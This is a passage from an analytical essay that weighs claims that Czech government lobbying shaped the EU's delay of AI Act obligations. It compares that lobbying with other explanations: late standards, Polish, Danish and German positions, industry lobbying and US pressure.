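There is a better case that the Czechs helped make a delay respectable. At the Luxembourg meeting, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen acknowledged for the first time that a delay was possible, according to PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025). Kai Zenner, an aide in Parliament, told Andrews around the same time that the Commission was "heavily divided". When an institution is divided, people who want a change can use a minister's public request to argue for it, and Kavalírek asked for more than anyone else who wanted to postpone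 the Act.

But Poland and Germany also spoke in favour of some kind of postponement that day, and nobody has shown that Virkkunen was responding to the Czechs in particular. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that, five days later, the Commission's internal discussions had still covered only the high-risk rules. If the broader reading of the Czech request is right, the Commission had not taken up all of it.

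### Did Prague build the coalition?

According to Sedlák, Kavalírek gradually won over other member states after his proposal. Sedlák does not name any of them.

Early signs for the Czech proposal were poor. Dariusz Standerski, the Polish deputy minister, told Bertuzzi he had heard from other governments during and after the June meeting that "it's not about freezing the enforcement", but about enforcing the Act under certain conditions. He also warned against a pause without conditions, which the Czechs had proposed. Standerski was promoting his own government's version, so he may have overestimated how much other governments agreed with it. The governments were still divided in late September.

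Denmark held the Council presidency at the time, so it had more opportunity than the Czech Republic to bring governments together. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, publicly defended the pause on 10 October, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Germany submitted a position paper on 23 October. Yet in December the presidency was still asking governments whether they agreed that the timetable needed extending, so no formal coalition was yet in place when the Commission made its proposal.

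By then Kavalírek was leaving government or had already left. He was working for the associations from January, and the Council did not agree its mandate until March. In comments sent in February, Germany, Denmark and Ireland argued for fixed dates, and Hungary accepted the new dates. The Czech government also sent comments, but none in the general remarks or at the opening of the article on dates, perhaps only because it was content with the draft.

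The Czech Republic's size also matters. A Council majority normally needs 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Czech Republic has a little over 2% of that population and Germany almost 19%. A small country can compensate by being persuasive and well prepared, but it has to win over many others.

None of this rules out effective Czech diplomacy. Officials do much of their diplomacy in phone calls and corridor conversations, and a Czech official may well have persuaded a hesitant colleague from another country. Kavalírek could greatly strengthen the claim with a joint paper, dated correspondence or confirmation from a foreign official that Czech lobbying changed that official's government's position.

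### Did the 2026 lobbying shape Parliament's text?

It cannot have produced the dates, because they were already in the Commission's proposal, seven weeks before the four associations announced Kavalírek's appointment.

The best evidence for some influence is that the co-rapporteurs listed the confederation among those whose input they declared. But they also listed its Swedish and French counterparts, as well as Google and Access Now. These organisations wanted different things, so they cannot all have got their way. The list is good evidence that the confederation had access to the co-rapporteurs, but not that its lobbying succeeded.

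The confederation clearly lost on registration. In November it had welcomed the end of the duty to register systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and presented this as an answer to long-standing Czech criticism. The committees restored the duty in a shorter form, and it is now law. They also dropped the link to standards that the confederation had praised. They kept the new reliefs for small mid-caps, but the Council wanted those too.

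Lobbying can also prevent things, which is harder to see. Some members wanted a much shorter delay, and the confederation may have helped persuade others to reject it. But the co-rapporteurs and the Council already supported the longer delay, so shorter ones had little chance anyway.

### What else explains the delay?

The late standards are the best single explanation for the delay. They were late regardless of lobbying, and the Commission, Parliament and the Council all cited them as a reason. They don't fully explain the delay, because the EU could have kept the requirements and postponed only the fines. Poland later suggested suspending penalties for high-risk systems for six to twelve months, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*.

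Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness helps to explain why the EU was willing to reopen the AI Act. In its announcement of the final vote, the Council traces the EU's drive to simplify its laws to Draghi's report and a similar one by Enrico Letta (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). But the drive covered areas ranging from farming to defence, so it does not explain why CV-screening tools got a 16-month delay.

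Poland is more likely than the Czech Republic to have influenced the original proposal, because the conditional delay it sought was closer to what the Commission proposed. Germany and France carried more weight in the Council, but TVP Info reports that they joined the supporters of a delay only shortly before the proposal.

Large companies were involved from the start, through the thirteen industry associations and alliances at the round table behind Poland's note to the Council of the EU. PISM cites a Corporate Europe Observatory estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up by more than a third in two years. That money went on many laws, and the amount spent doesn't show that the lobbying succeeded, but it paid for far more lobbying than four associations could have done through one ambassador.

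The US government also pressed for looser rules. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and PISM points to American threats of high tariffs. Eleven days before the proposal, The Express Tribune's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025) reported that the Commission was considering a delay after pressure from business and the Trump administration. The American complaints were about European digital rules in general, so it is hard to say how much they affected these dates.

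Critics of the omnibus may find it convenient to exaggerate how much powerful foreigners influenced it. PISM, for example, thinks the omnibus benefits American technology companies at Europe's expense.

### What would have happened without the Czech request?

Without the Czech lobbying, the Commission would probably still have proposed a delay, with much the same dates. The standards would have been just as late, Poland's note would still have been in the ministers' papers, and the companies and the Americans would have kept up the pressure. But if the standards had been on time, the Czechs would have lacked their best argument, and their request would probably have failed.

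The Czechs may have had some effect on the length of the delay. A request for two years can make 16 months look like a compromise. The Commission also seems to have decided late, since the Express Tribune article still mentions a one-year grace period. But the chief executives asked for two years only a month after Kavalírek did, so the Commission would have heard that request anyway.

### How strong is each claim?

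The claim about the agenda is partly true. The Czech government did not introduce the idea of a delay, but it was among the first to argue for one at ministerial level and apparently the first to say how long it should be. This quite likely helped a little, by showing the Commission that a proposal would find support.

The claim about the Council is possible but unproven. The Czech government was among those that wanted a delay, and it probably encouraged others to join them. The evidence that it led the group comes from Kavalírek, his current employer and the Czech press, while the public record points more to Poland, Denmark and Germany.

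The claim about Parliament is the weakest. It is almost certainly wrong about the dates, because they were written down before the lobbying campaign began. The confederation may have influenced some detail of the committees' text, but nobody has yet identified one.
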